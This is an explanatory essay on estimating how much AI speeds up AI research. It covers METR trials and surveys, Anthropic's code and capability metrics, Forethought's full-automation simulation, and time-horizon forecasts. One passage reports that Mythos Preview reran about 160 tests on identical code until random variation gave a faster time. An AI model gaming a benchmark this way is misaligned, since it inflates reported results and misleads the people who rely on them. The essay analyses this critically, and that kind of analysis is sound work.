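A trial can understate the time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours without AI. With AI, five take 9 hours each and the other five take 2 hours each. AI cuts the total from 100 hours to 55, a saving of 45 per cent. But if the developer submits only the first five tasks, the measured saving will be 10 per cent.

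METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers choosier. Some of them ran several agents at once and couldn't say how long each task had taken. METR thinks the estimates are probably lower bounds, and that AI was speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* reweights the results across tasks and developers and gets a speed-up of 20 per cent, using values its author chose to favour a high figure.

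The middle term of the feedback condition is the gain from a slightly better AI. Even a perfect trial of this kind would not measure that gain, because it would compare AI with no AI. Cunningham and colleagues ask for a trial that measures the benefit of extra capability. A laboratory could run one by giving some teams its newest model and others the previous one. Few people would refuse to take part because they had to use the older model.

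### What staff report

Surveys are cheaper than trials and can reach people inside AI companies, but respondents have to imagine how they would have worked without AI. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers about their gains from AI. The median worker claimed to do tasks 3 times as fast with AI, but to produce only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question (METR, 2026).

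AI can speed up work more than it raises the work's value, because people take on extra tasks that AI has made quicker. Suppose a researcher used to spend a 40-hour week on four equally important analyses. With AI, the same four take 20 hours, and the researcher spends the other 20 on dashboards that would have taken 100 hours by hand. Without AI, the week's work would have taken 140 hours, so the speed-up is 3.5-fold. If the dashboards together are worth as much as one analysis, the week's value has risen by only a quarter.

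METR has several reasons to suspect that even the value figures are too high. Its own staff, who know about the gap between what participants believed and what the first trial measured, gave lower answers than any other group in the survey. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied, so those who did may be unusually keen on AI.

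On one of the questions, the median respondent estimated a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. These estimates imply that better AI raised a worker's value by a factor of about 1.5 between March 2025 and March 2026.

Anthropic's technical staff gave a higher figure in a survey comparing their productivity with and without Claude Mythos Preview. In the model's April 2026 system card (a report that accompanies a new model), Anthropic reported that answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about 4 times. According to METR, the survey was a poll of 130 people on Slack, an office messaging service.

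Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that Anthropic did not explain what the figure means or how seriously it took the survey. METR suspects that Anthropic's staff compared how long their current tasks would take with and without AI, as in the dashboard example, which would raise their estimates. In a separate survey of 18 staff, only one thought that Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Respondents said its weaknesses included handling ambiguous week-long tasks and checking its own work.

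### More code and more experiments

Companies can count what their staff and AI systems do without asking anyone to imagine a world without AI. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates what this would imply for research output, assuming that coding used to take half of a researcher's time and that AI does not help with the other half. If code and other work combine with equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 1, eight times the code gives $\sqrt{8}$, or about 2.8 times, the research output.

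The answer hardly depends on how well code substitutes for other work:

| Elasticity of substitution | Coding speed-up per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23× | 17% | 2.75× |
| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.83× |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91× |

If other work is the bottleneck, as in the first row, sensible researchers spend less time coding. Their code output can then rise eightfold only if AI has made coding enormously faster, which frees a lot of time for other work. If code is a good substitute for other work, researchers code nearly all day, so a much smaller speed-up produces the same eightfold rise.

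The calculation treats a line of code from 2026 as equal to a line from 2023. In METR's first trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code has become 1.83 times as wordy, the true increase is 4.4-fold. Kwa also allows for AI helping less with the most important code, and gets a gain of 1.8 to 2.1 times. Staff may also write programs they would never have bothered with before, or write code because it has become more fun. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5 times, and he notes that colleagues at METR disagree with his conclusion.

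Counting experiments has the same weakness. Anthropic's system card describes a session in which Mythos Preview had finished speeding up a program and then ran about 160 more tests, most of them on identical code, until random variation produced a faster time. Measured by experiments per day, the session would look very productive, although the extra tests did not improve the program.

Research effort also includes experimental compute, which faster coding does not increase. Kwa quotes an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt that progress rises with the 0.55 power of researchers' output when compute is fixed. Multiplying researchers' output by 2.8 would then make overall progress 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the pace of progress would require multiplying output by 3.5.

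Anthropic expects a much weaker effect. It estimates that its staff's fourfold gain makes overall progress less than twice as fast, and that doubling progress would require a gain about ten times as large, or roughly 40-fold. If progress follows a power law in the size of the gain, this implies an exponent of about 0.19, and the fourfold gain would speed up progress by only about 30 per cent. Anthropic has not published the estimates behind these figures, so outsiders can't tell why the exponent is so far from Greenblatt's.

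In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published the same month, still found no sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI. These statements are compatible. Suppose Claude's 26 per cent is measured by the time the research would once have taken people, and that this part now takes them no time. They could then finish the same work in 74 per cent of the time, or about 1.35 times as fast. To double their output, they would also have to do the remaining work about 1.5 times as fast, and even that would not give them more compute for experiments.

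Some company measures assess judgement, which is closer than volume to what a laboratory needs from a researcher. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of decisions about AI research, in which Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for the Claude models of 2025. But a better decision may save an hour or six months, so the percentage can't be converted into research effort.

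Anthropic also checked whether its models were improving faster. On its own version of the ECI, they had improved 1.9 to 4.3 times as fast in the period leading up to Mythos Preview as before, depending on where Anthropic split the trend. It then interviewed the people behind the improvements, who said that the AI models of the time had given them no significant help. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence and the evidence it can least support in public, because the details are secret. In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, some staff claimed that it had made major research contributions by itself. When Anthropic checked, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than they first seemed, and that in some cases the model had carried out a person's idea.

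Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose that companies also track how researchers spend their time and what share of research spending goes to capital rather than labour. Anthropic and OpenAI already publish some measures of this kind, including how often people have to step in during tasks of different lengths. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), neither company has said what level of any of these measures would lead it to limit its use of AI in research.

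### Calibrating the condition

Cunningham and colleagues put rough numbers into the feedback condition. They assume that efficiency and research effort both triple every year, which gives an r of 1. For the last term they use the slope of 6.5 ECI points per log unit of effective compute. The middle term must then be at least

$$\frac{1}{1 \times 6.5} \approx 0.15$$

so each extra ECI point must add about 15 per cent to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7. Anthropic would therefore meet the condition if switching from the older model to the newer one made its research about 15 per cent more productive.

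To see whether AI has been that useful, they compare two dates. In February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet together with its coding agent, no study had conclusively shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more. If Anthropic's staff became four times as productive over those 16 points, the gain per point was

$$\frac{\ln 4}{16} \approx 0.087$$

or about 9 per cent. This is below 15 per cent, so Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress was probably not yet sustaining its own acceleration.

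The conclusion depends on r. Of the published and derived values, one of the higher ones is 2.1, the result if efficiency improves tenfold a year while effort triples. With that value, the threshold falls to

$$\frac{1}{2.1 \times 6.5} \approx 0.073$$

or about 7 per cent, and a gain of 9 per cent would be enough. This is simple arithmetic, not a result from Cunningham and colleagues, but it reverses their verdict by changing one input within the range of published estimates.

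An r of 2.1 does not fit well with a slope of 6.5, however. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, better algorithms alone would add 15 ECI points annually, which leaves no room for the contribution of larger training runs in an observed rise of 14 or 15 points. Multiplying r by the slope gives the points gained each year from algorithms divided by the growth rate of effort, so the threshold is

$$\frac{\text{yearly growth rate of effort}}{\text{ECI points per year from algorithms}}$$

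With effort tripling each year, a gain of 9 per cent per point is enough only if algorithms contribute about 13 points a year, which is nearly the whole observed rise. The slope of 4 from models within the same family implies that algorithms contribute about 8.5 points a year, in which case the gain would have to be at least 13 per cent per point.

The 9 per cent figure is also probably too high. Besides the doubts about the survey, the calculation counts a fourfold gain for staff as a fourfold gain in research effort, even though experimental compute did not become four times as productive. The next table corrects for this using two weights for researchers: Greenblatt's 0.55 and the roughly 0.3 that AI companies' spending suggests. The last column uses the slope of 6.5.

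| Weight of researchers in effort | Rise in effort over 16 points | Rise per point | r needed for self-sustaining acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4-fold | 9% | 1.8 |
| 0.55 | 2.1-fold | 5% | 3.2 |
| 0.3 | 1.5-fold | 3% | 5.9 |

With either correction, an r of 2.1 is no longer enough. METR's survey suggests a still smaller effect. If a year of AI progress is worth 14 or 15 points and raised the multiplier on workers' value from 1.3 to 2, their value rose by about 3 per cent per point, even before any allowance for compute.

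Other errors could make the true figure higher. The calculation averages over 16 points, but AI has probably become more useful with each recent model. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last eight points, it would be about 17 per cent per point, and the condition would hold at an r of 1. Cunningham and colleagues expect the response to keep rising and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Their comparison also mixes two models, because the 16 points are for Opus 4.8 and the survey was about Mythos Preview.

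Another way to estimate the middle term is to use spending shares as elasticities. One ECI point is equivalent to roughly 16 to 35 per cent more copies of the older model, so if a laboratory spent a tenth of its research budget on AI labour, each point would add only 1.5 to 3 per cent to research effort. At an r of 1, the laboratory would have to spend at least half of its budget on AI labour to reach the threshold. With the lower estimate of 16 per cent, even the whole budget would not quite be enough.

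The condition also leaves out a second loop. Researchers can make finished models need less compute to run, which lets a laboratory run more AI researchers on the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop adds to the first one. If the first loop had a strength of 0.8 and the second added 0.3, progress would accelerate even though neither loop would be strong enough alone. They suspect that the second loop is currently weak, because agents in METR's speedrun experiment soon stopped finding improvements however much they spent.

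### Simulating full automation

Research effort would respond much more strongly to capability if AI did all the research. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden simulated that case for Forethought in 2025, in the essay where they estimate r at about 1.2 after automation. They replace every human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that each think 30 times as fast, so the laboratory has 900 times as much research labour but the same computing power. The result depends mainly on how much progress speeds up at first, on r, and on how far software can improve before it reaches its limits.

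For the initial speed-up, Forethought uses a range from 2 to 32 times with a median of 8. In one survey, five AI researchers estimated how much labour on this scale would speed up AI progress as a whole, and their answers ranged from 2 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of 5. If software accounts for half of all progress, that means software would improve 10 times as fast. A simple formula gives 15:

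$$30^{0.3} \times 30^{0.5} \approx 2.8 \times 5.5 \approx 15$$

The first factor is the gain from having 30 times as many researchers, and the second is the gain from their speed. Giving labour and experimental compute equal weight limits both factors. Duplicated work makes the gain from numbers smaller. Forethought chose a median below these estimates partly because earlier AI systems might already have made the easy improvements.

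After the initial jump, the simulation proceeds one doubling of software at a time:

$$\text{next doubling time} = \text{last doubling time} \times 2^{\,p\left(\frac{1}{r}-1\right)}$$

Here p is the percentage by which progress speeds up when parallel labour rises by 1 per cent. In the median case p is 0.3 and r is 1.2, so each doubling takes about 3 per cent less time than the one before. Forethought assumes that software doubled every three months before automation, so with an eightfold speed-up the first doubling takes 11 days. As software approaches its limits, r falls. It drops below 1 after a sixth of the distance, and each doubling then takes longer than the last.

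Besides the roughly 60 per cent chance that progress keeps speeding up at first, Forethought reports a chance of about 60 per cent that AI makes more than three years of progress in less than one year. This can happen even if progress doesn't accelerate after the initial jump. Three years of overall progress equal six years of software progress, so a laboratory whose software improved at a constant six times the old rate would make that much progress in a year. Under Forethought's range for the initial speed-up, the chance of at least a sixfold jump is 60 per cent. This headline result therefore seems to depend more on the guess about the initial jump than on r.

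That jump is sensitive to how much experiments matter. If researchers' labour has a weight of 0.3 instead of 0.5, the simple formula gives a speed-up of 5 instead of 15. The formula also assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and experimental compute. With that elasticity and equal weights, 900 times the labour raises research effort 30-fold. At an elasticity of 0.75, effort rises only about sixfold, and at 0.5 it less than doubles. The available estimates for AI companies conflict too much to choose between these cases.

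Forethought expects AI researchers to find ways around a shortage of compute, and it cites interviews in which human researchers expected only a 40 per cent slowdown if they had a tenth of the compute. But they were imagining a modest change to a laboratory they knew, whereas if 900 times as much labour shared the same chips, each unit of labour would have about a thousandth of the compute.

Training time is another limit. A better method does not help with research until the laboratory has trained a model that uses it. Burtsev shows that if training takes a fixed time, extra research effort can't raise an improvement's growth above a certain rate. With a reproduction number of 1.2 and six months between models, that limit is 20 per cent per generation, or 44 per cent a year. Forethought tested a version in which the laboratory uses some of its efficiency gains to shorten training, and the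 results barely changed. That version avoids Burtsev's limit by assuming that the time between models can keep shrinking.

The simulation also leaves out the time people would take to understand the new methods, test the models for safety or assess legal risks. If managers required a two-week review after each doubling of software, the first doubling would take 25 days instead of 11 in the median case. At that pace, a year would bring about 14 doublings, which is less than two years of overall progress at the old rate. Cunningham and colleagues also cite obstacles outside the laboratory, such as the local opposition that led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

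Forecasters who did not assume full automation were more cautious. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong record of past predictions) gave 8 per cent. Forethought's 60 per cent is compatible with these forecasts because it applies only if AI has taken over all the research and nobody slows it down.

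## What extrapolation assumes and how past extrapolations have fared

An extrapolation applies a past growth rate to the future. If algorithmic efficiency has tripled every year, for example, five more years at that rate would multiply it by 243. This calculation leaves out research effort, but according to the Jones equation, efficiency will keep tripling only if effort keeps growing at its old rate and λ and β stay the same. The past growth must also have been balanced growth, and efficiency must be far from any ceiling.

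### If effort grows more slowly

Suppose r is 1 and effort has tripled every year but will now grow only 1.5-fold a year. Efficiency growth will eventually slow to 1.5-fold a year too. The table shows this transition when λ and β are both 1.

| Years since the slowdown | Growth of A in that year | Level of A | Level of A on the old trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.35× | 2.4 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.86× | 4.4 | 9 |
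| 3 | 1.69× | 7.4 | 27 |
| 4 | 1.61× | 12 | 81 |
| 5 | 1.57× | 19 | 243 |

A forecast that ignored the slowdown would be 27 per cent too high after one year and 13 times too high after five. With both exponents at 0.5, growth slows more gradually and A reaches 33 after five years, still far below 243.

Effort can't triple every year for ever, because someone has to pay for it. If a laboratory spends $10 billion on research this year and triples its effort every year, in five years it will be spending $2.4 trillion a year at today's prices, or about $410 billion if its input prices fall by 30 per cent a year. Cunningham and colleagues mention that the economy might not grow fast enough to support such investment. They also note that laboratories get most of the money they spend from outside investors, not customers, so the growth of effort depends on what investors expect.

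Construction takes time too. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a laboratory can rent up to $30 million worth of chips almost immediately. An investment of $10 billion to $30 billion requires a very large data centre or a power plant, which takes two to three years to build. An investment of $300 billion requires a new chip factory, which takes four to five years.

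### If the past was unusual

Young fields often improve faster than their research effort can sustain. For the imaginary chess engine from the discussion of Stockfish, tests grew at 23 per cent a year and efficiency grew at an average of 55 per cent a year over ten years, both compounded continuously. Extending that average over the next ten years would give a gain of e^5.5, or about 245-fold. The fitted equation gives about 12-fold, even though tests keep growing at the same rate.

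The exponents may also change. If β rose from 1 to 2 while λ stayed at 1, r would fall to 0.5, and effort that triples every year would eventually sustain efficiency growth of only 1.7-fold a year. This could happen if researchers used up the ideas that a breakthrough had made available. A new breakthrough could have the opposite effect. A forecaster would probably notice either change only after progress had slowed or sped up.

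### Ceilings and growth spurts

A ceiling is hard to detect from the early part of a trend. In their 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with a 95 per cent interval from 166 to 240 days. If the horizon follows a logistic curve, which looks exponential at first and then flattens, and has reached a tenth of its maximum, it can grow at most another tenfold. But it would still be growing at 90 per cent of its original rate, and that slowdown would be too small to distinguish from the uncertainty in the estimate.

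METR reports that an exponential fits the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve, which would reach infinity at a fixed date. It rejects a logistic curve because it has seen no sign of slowing. It adds that if the data cover only the early part of a logistic curve, small changes in the data produce wildly different estimates of its ceiling.

Progress can also stall, as in the earlier example, when AI improves only one of two processes that training requires. Cunningham and colleagues add up the two computing costs:

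$$\frac{1}{A} = \frac{1}{A_1} + \frac{1}{A_2}$$

Suppose the second process, which AI improves, initially accounts for 90 per cent of the cost and its efficiency triples every year, while the first stays the same.

| Year | $A_2$ | Overall efficiency A | Growth of A in that year | Second process's share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 1 | – | 90% |
| 1 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 2.5× | 75% |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | 2× | 50% |
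| 3 | 30 | 7.5 | 1.5× | 25% |
| 4 | 90 | 9 | 1.2× | 10% |
| 5 | 270 | 9.6 | 1.07× | 4% |

Overall efficiency, A, rises fivefold in the first two years. Extrapolating that growth would predict another fivefold gain by year 4, but the actual gain is 1.8-fold, and A can't exceed 10 unless the first process also improves. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. The elasticity of A with respect to $A_2$ equals the second process's share of the cost, which falls as that process improves. AI systems could therefore improve the second process faster and faster with less and less effect on overall efficiency.

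A low natural limit has a similar effect. If the code that runs calculations on a chip already uses half of the chip's capacity, better code can at most double the speed. Other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may still have much room to improve. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI may help most where results take few resources to check, such as making finished models cheaper to run, and less with new model designs.

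### A forecast in which compute slows down

Compute, staff and efficiency have grown together, so past data provide little evidence of what research would achieve with a fixed amount of compute. Anyone who forecasts a slowdown therefore has to make an assumption about this.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that compute is what limits research. In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithmic efficiency follows the Jones equation with experimental compute as the only input. Once efficiency has settled into balanced growth, the growth rate of the horizon is

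$$g_Y = \gamma\,(g_C + r\,g_E)$$

where $g_C$ is the growth rate of training compute and $g_E$ that of experimental compute. The coefficient γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1 per cent and the algorithms stay the same. If both kinds of compute grow at the same rate g, the right side becomes $\gamma(1+r)g$, so halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the horizon.

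This works only if γ is constant. Whitfill and colleagues infer that it has been, because the horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. As a check, they compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, since models in the same family share the same algorithms. They estimated most of the horizons from other benchmarks. A single slope explained 91 per cent of the variation that remained after accounting for differences between families and between benchmarks. Adjusting for models with an inefficient balance of size and training data raised this to 95 per cent.

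The estimated γ was about 0.45. If r is 0.95, roughly what Ho and Whitfill found for OpenAI, the horizon should grow about 0.9 times as fast as compute. This fits OpenAI's history well, since the two grew at nearly the same rate. But the horizons levelled off somewhat among the largest models, so γ may fall as compute grows.

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projection of its compute spending, as the press reported it in September 2025. In that projection, spending grows at about its historical pace until roughly 2028 and then more slowly. They assumed that spending would keep growing at its 2029–2030 rate after 2030, and that computation would keep getting cheaper at its 2018–2025 rate.

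| Milestone | Assumption about γ | Effect of the slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% success | Constant | 2 years later |
| One-month tasks, 50% success | Constant | 2033 instead of 2029 |
| One-month tasks, 80% success | Constant | 7 years later |
| One-week tasks, 50% success | Falls as compute grows | 7 years later |

A slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the progress towards them has to happen in the slow period. Suppose the horizon doubles every 7 months before the slowdown and every 28 months once it begins. A milestone one doubling into the slow period arrives 21 months late, and a milestone three doublings into it arrives more than five years late.

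Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference. If staff keep growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45 per cent instead of 50. Leaving out AI labour matters more. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their model rules out a self-sustaining acceleration by assumption, so it can't be evidence against one.

### METR's trend since 2025

Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their 207-day doubling time to estimate when AI would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. Their central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80 per cent interval about two years wide. They noted that progress might have sped up in 2024, which could bring the date forward to 2027 or even late 2026. They had little confidence in the faster trend, because it rested on only seven models.

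So far, the faster trend has been more accurate. In January 2026, METR (2026) recalculated the horizons with more long tasks. The doubling time since 2019 was 196 days, almost the same as before, but since 2024 it was 89 days. Epoch AI found a similar speed-up in the ECI of the best models, starting in April 2024.

In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, according to Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. The next table extrapolates from that point at three of the published rates.

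| Doubling time | Period of the data | Growth per year | One-month horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 2019–2025 | 3.4× | Spring 2028 |
| 131 days | Since 2023 | 6.9× | Mid-2027 |
| 89 days | Since 2024 | 17× | Early 2027 |

Even the slowest rate now gives a date about a year earlier than the original forecast, because the starting point is higher. At either of the faster rates, the horizon reaches the one-month mark before OpenAI's projected slowdown begins, so the slowdown would delay only longer milestones.

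These dates are much less certain than they look. The 95 per cent interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. That is a range of 3.6 doublings, almost as many as the 3.8 between 12 hours and a month. The growth rate also depends on the choice of tasks. With METR's old task set, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, or 10-fold growth a year instead of 17-fold. METR also corrected a fitting mistake in March 2026, so the January figures may be slightly out of date.

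Human completion times seem to matter less for the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for failed human attempts and uncertainty in the recorded times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent. The horizons themselves were less stable, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would shift them by a factor of 2.3. METR may also have given harder tasks to more skilled people, an untested bias that could change the doubling time.

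Part of the speed-up may come from the time-horizon scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones are hardly any harder for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models' horizons passed through this easier range between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, so steady improvement could have looked like an acceleration. But the horizon kept growing quickly afterwards, from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later, a doubling time of just under four months.

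The estimated returns to research depend heavily on the period chosen. If effort triples every year, the ratio of horizon growth to effort growth is 1.1 with the 207-day doubling time and 2.6 with the 89-day one.

### Forecasts that were too low, and one that was too high

Planned Obsolescence describes a forecast that went out of date within weeks. On 14 January 2026 its author, who works at METR, predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a middle range of 15 to 40 hours. The long-run trend alone implied somewhat less than 20 hours. After the result for Opus 4.6 in February, the author thought it implausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks ten months later, and raised the guess to over 100 hours.

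Others expected the trend to slow. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, an essay from early 2026, predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable fraction of compute spending. This is sensible reasoning, since a laboratory can multiply a small budget item much faster than a large one. But the slowdown had not appeared by November, at least on tasks that a computer can check. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts about AI, also said in 2026 that benchmark results suggested its median expert was underestimating progress.

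The best-known forecast that was too high is AI 2027, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. In the scenario, AI speeds up its own development, so it was not a simple extrapolation. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared its numbers for 2025 with what happened and found progress at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. A preliminary update in July 2026 raised this to about 75 per cent. The result depends on how the predictions are averaged, since the median over individual predictions was 84 per cent.

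The group's forecasts have changed a lot since then. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead shortened their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5 (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). Kokotajlo's median date for AI that a company would keep over all its human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November, all the forecasters in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) thought AI would probably surpass the best human AI researchers during 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down.

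The November change followed a METR study of Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026. METR concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports a figure of 1.9 on Anthropic's own capability index, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Eighty per cent of the increase from 1 to 1.9 is about 0.7, so AI would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which Lifland and colleagues put five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

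Progress can be behind the scenario on one measure and ahead of it on another. The 65 per cent is how far a set of numbers had moved by the end of 2025, while the 1.7 is the factor by which AI was speeding up research in October 2026. Few people expected a speedup that large. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to make progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast that year.

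METR is confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the acceleration. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez adds that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but that none of these explains why it lasted. If METR is right, progress at Anthropic is no longer proportional to compute growth, although the model of Whitfill and colleagues requires it to be. But outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the public report. METR also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

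Results from less tidy work are weaker. In November 2026, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). One task required models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's figures for research tasks inside the company. The length of those tasks that models could complete 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. These figures cover only four months at one company, but they concern the work that matters most for the returns to research.

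### Extending the trend or modelling the inputs

The argument for simply extending the trend is that this has worked. The horizon grew exponentially for more than six years while the methods behind it changed repeatedly, and people who expected it to flatten have so far been wrong. A trend also includes the effects of causes that nobody has identified. Modelling the inputs instead requires a value for r, and dividing growth rates for AI gives values from 0.37 to 2.1 if effort triples every year.

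The trend kept going up, but its rate changed in 2024 and, at Anthropic, perhaps again in October 2025, so a forecaster has to choose which years to extend. Extrapolation's good record also comes entirely from a period when compute and staff grew quickly. It is evidence that predictions of a plateau were wrong while laboratories kept expanding, but it has little bearing on what would happen if they stopped expanding.

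Task length may also stop being a useful measure of ability as tasks get longer. Planned Obsolescence points out that a team can divide a month-long software project into parts but can't usefully divide an hour of debugging. If year-long projects are mostly collections of shorter tasks, an agent that handles two-week tasks reliably might soon handle much longer ones, and its measured horizon would rise sharply without a matching rise in ability. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) notes a related problem: nobody knows what horizon an agent would need to automate coding, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

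Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. They assume that the gain above 1 doubles at regular intervals, so a speed-up of 1.5 times would become 2, then 3, then 5. This speed-up is closer to what a model of research effort needs, but the method still extrapolates a trend and relies on disputed estimates of productivity.

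The choice depends heavily on how far ahead the forecast looks. In the example at the start, cutting the growth of effort from 3-fold to 1.5-fold made the trend forecast 27 per cent too high after a year. That error is small compared with the uncertainty about how fast efficiency is growing now, so it is reasonable to extend the trend when forecasting the next year. After five years the same forecast was 13 times too high, so a forecaster looking that far ahead would need to estimate how much laboratories will spend, what they will be able to build and how much of the research AI will do. Nobody has yet been able to test such a forecast against a real slowdown. The first good opportunity may come around 2028, if OpenAI's compute growth slows as the company projected.
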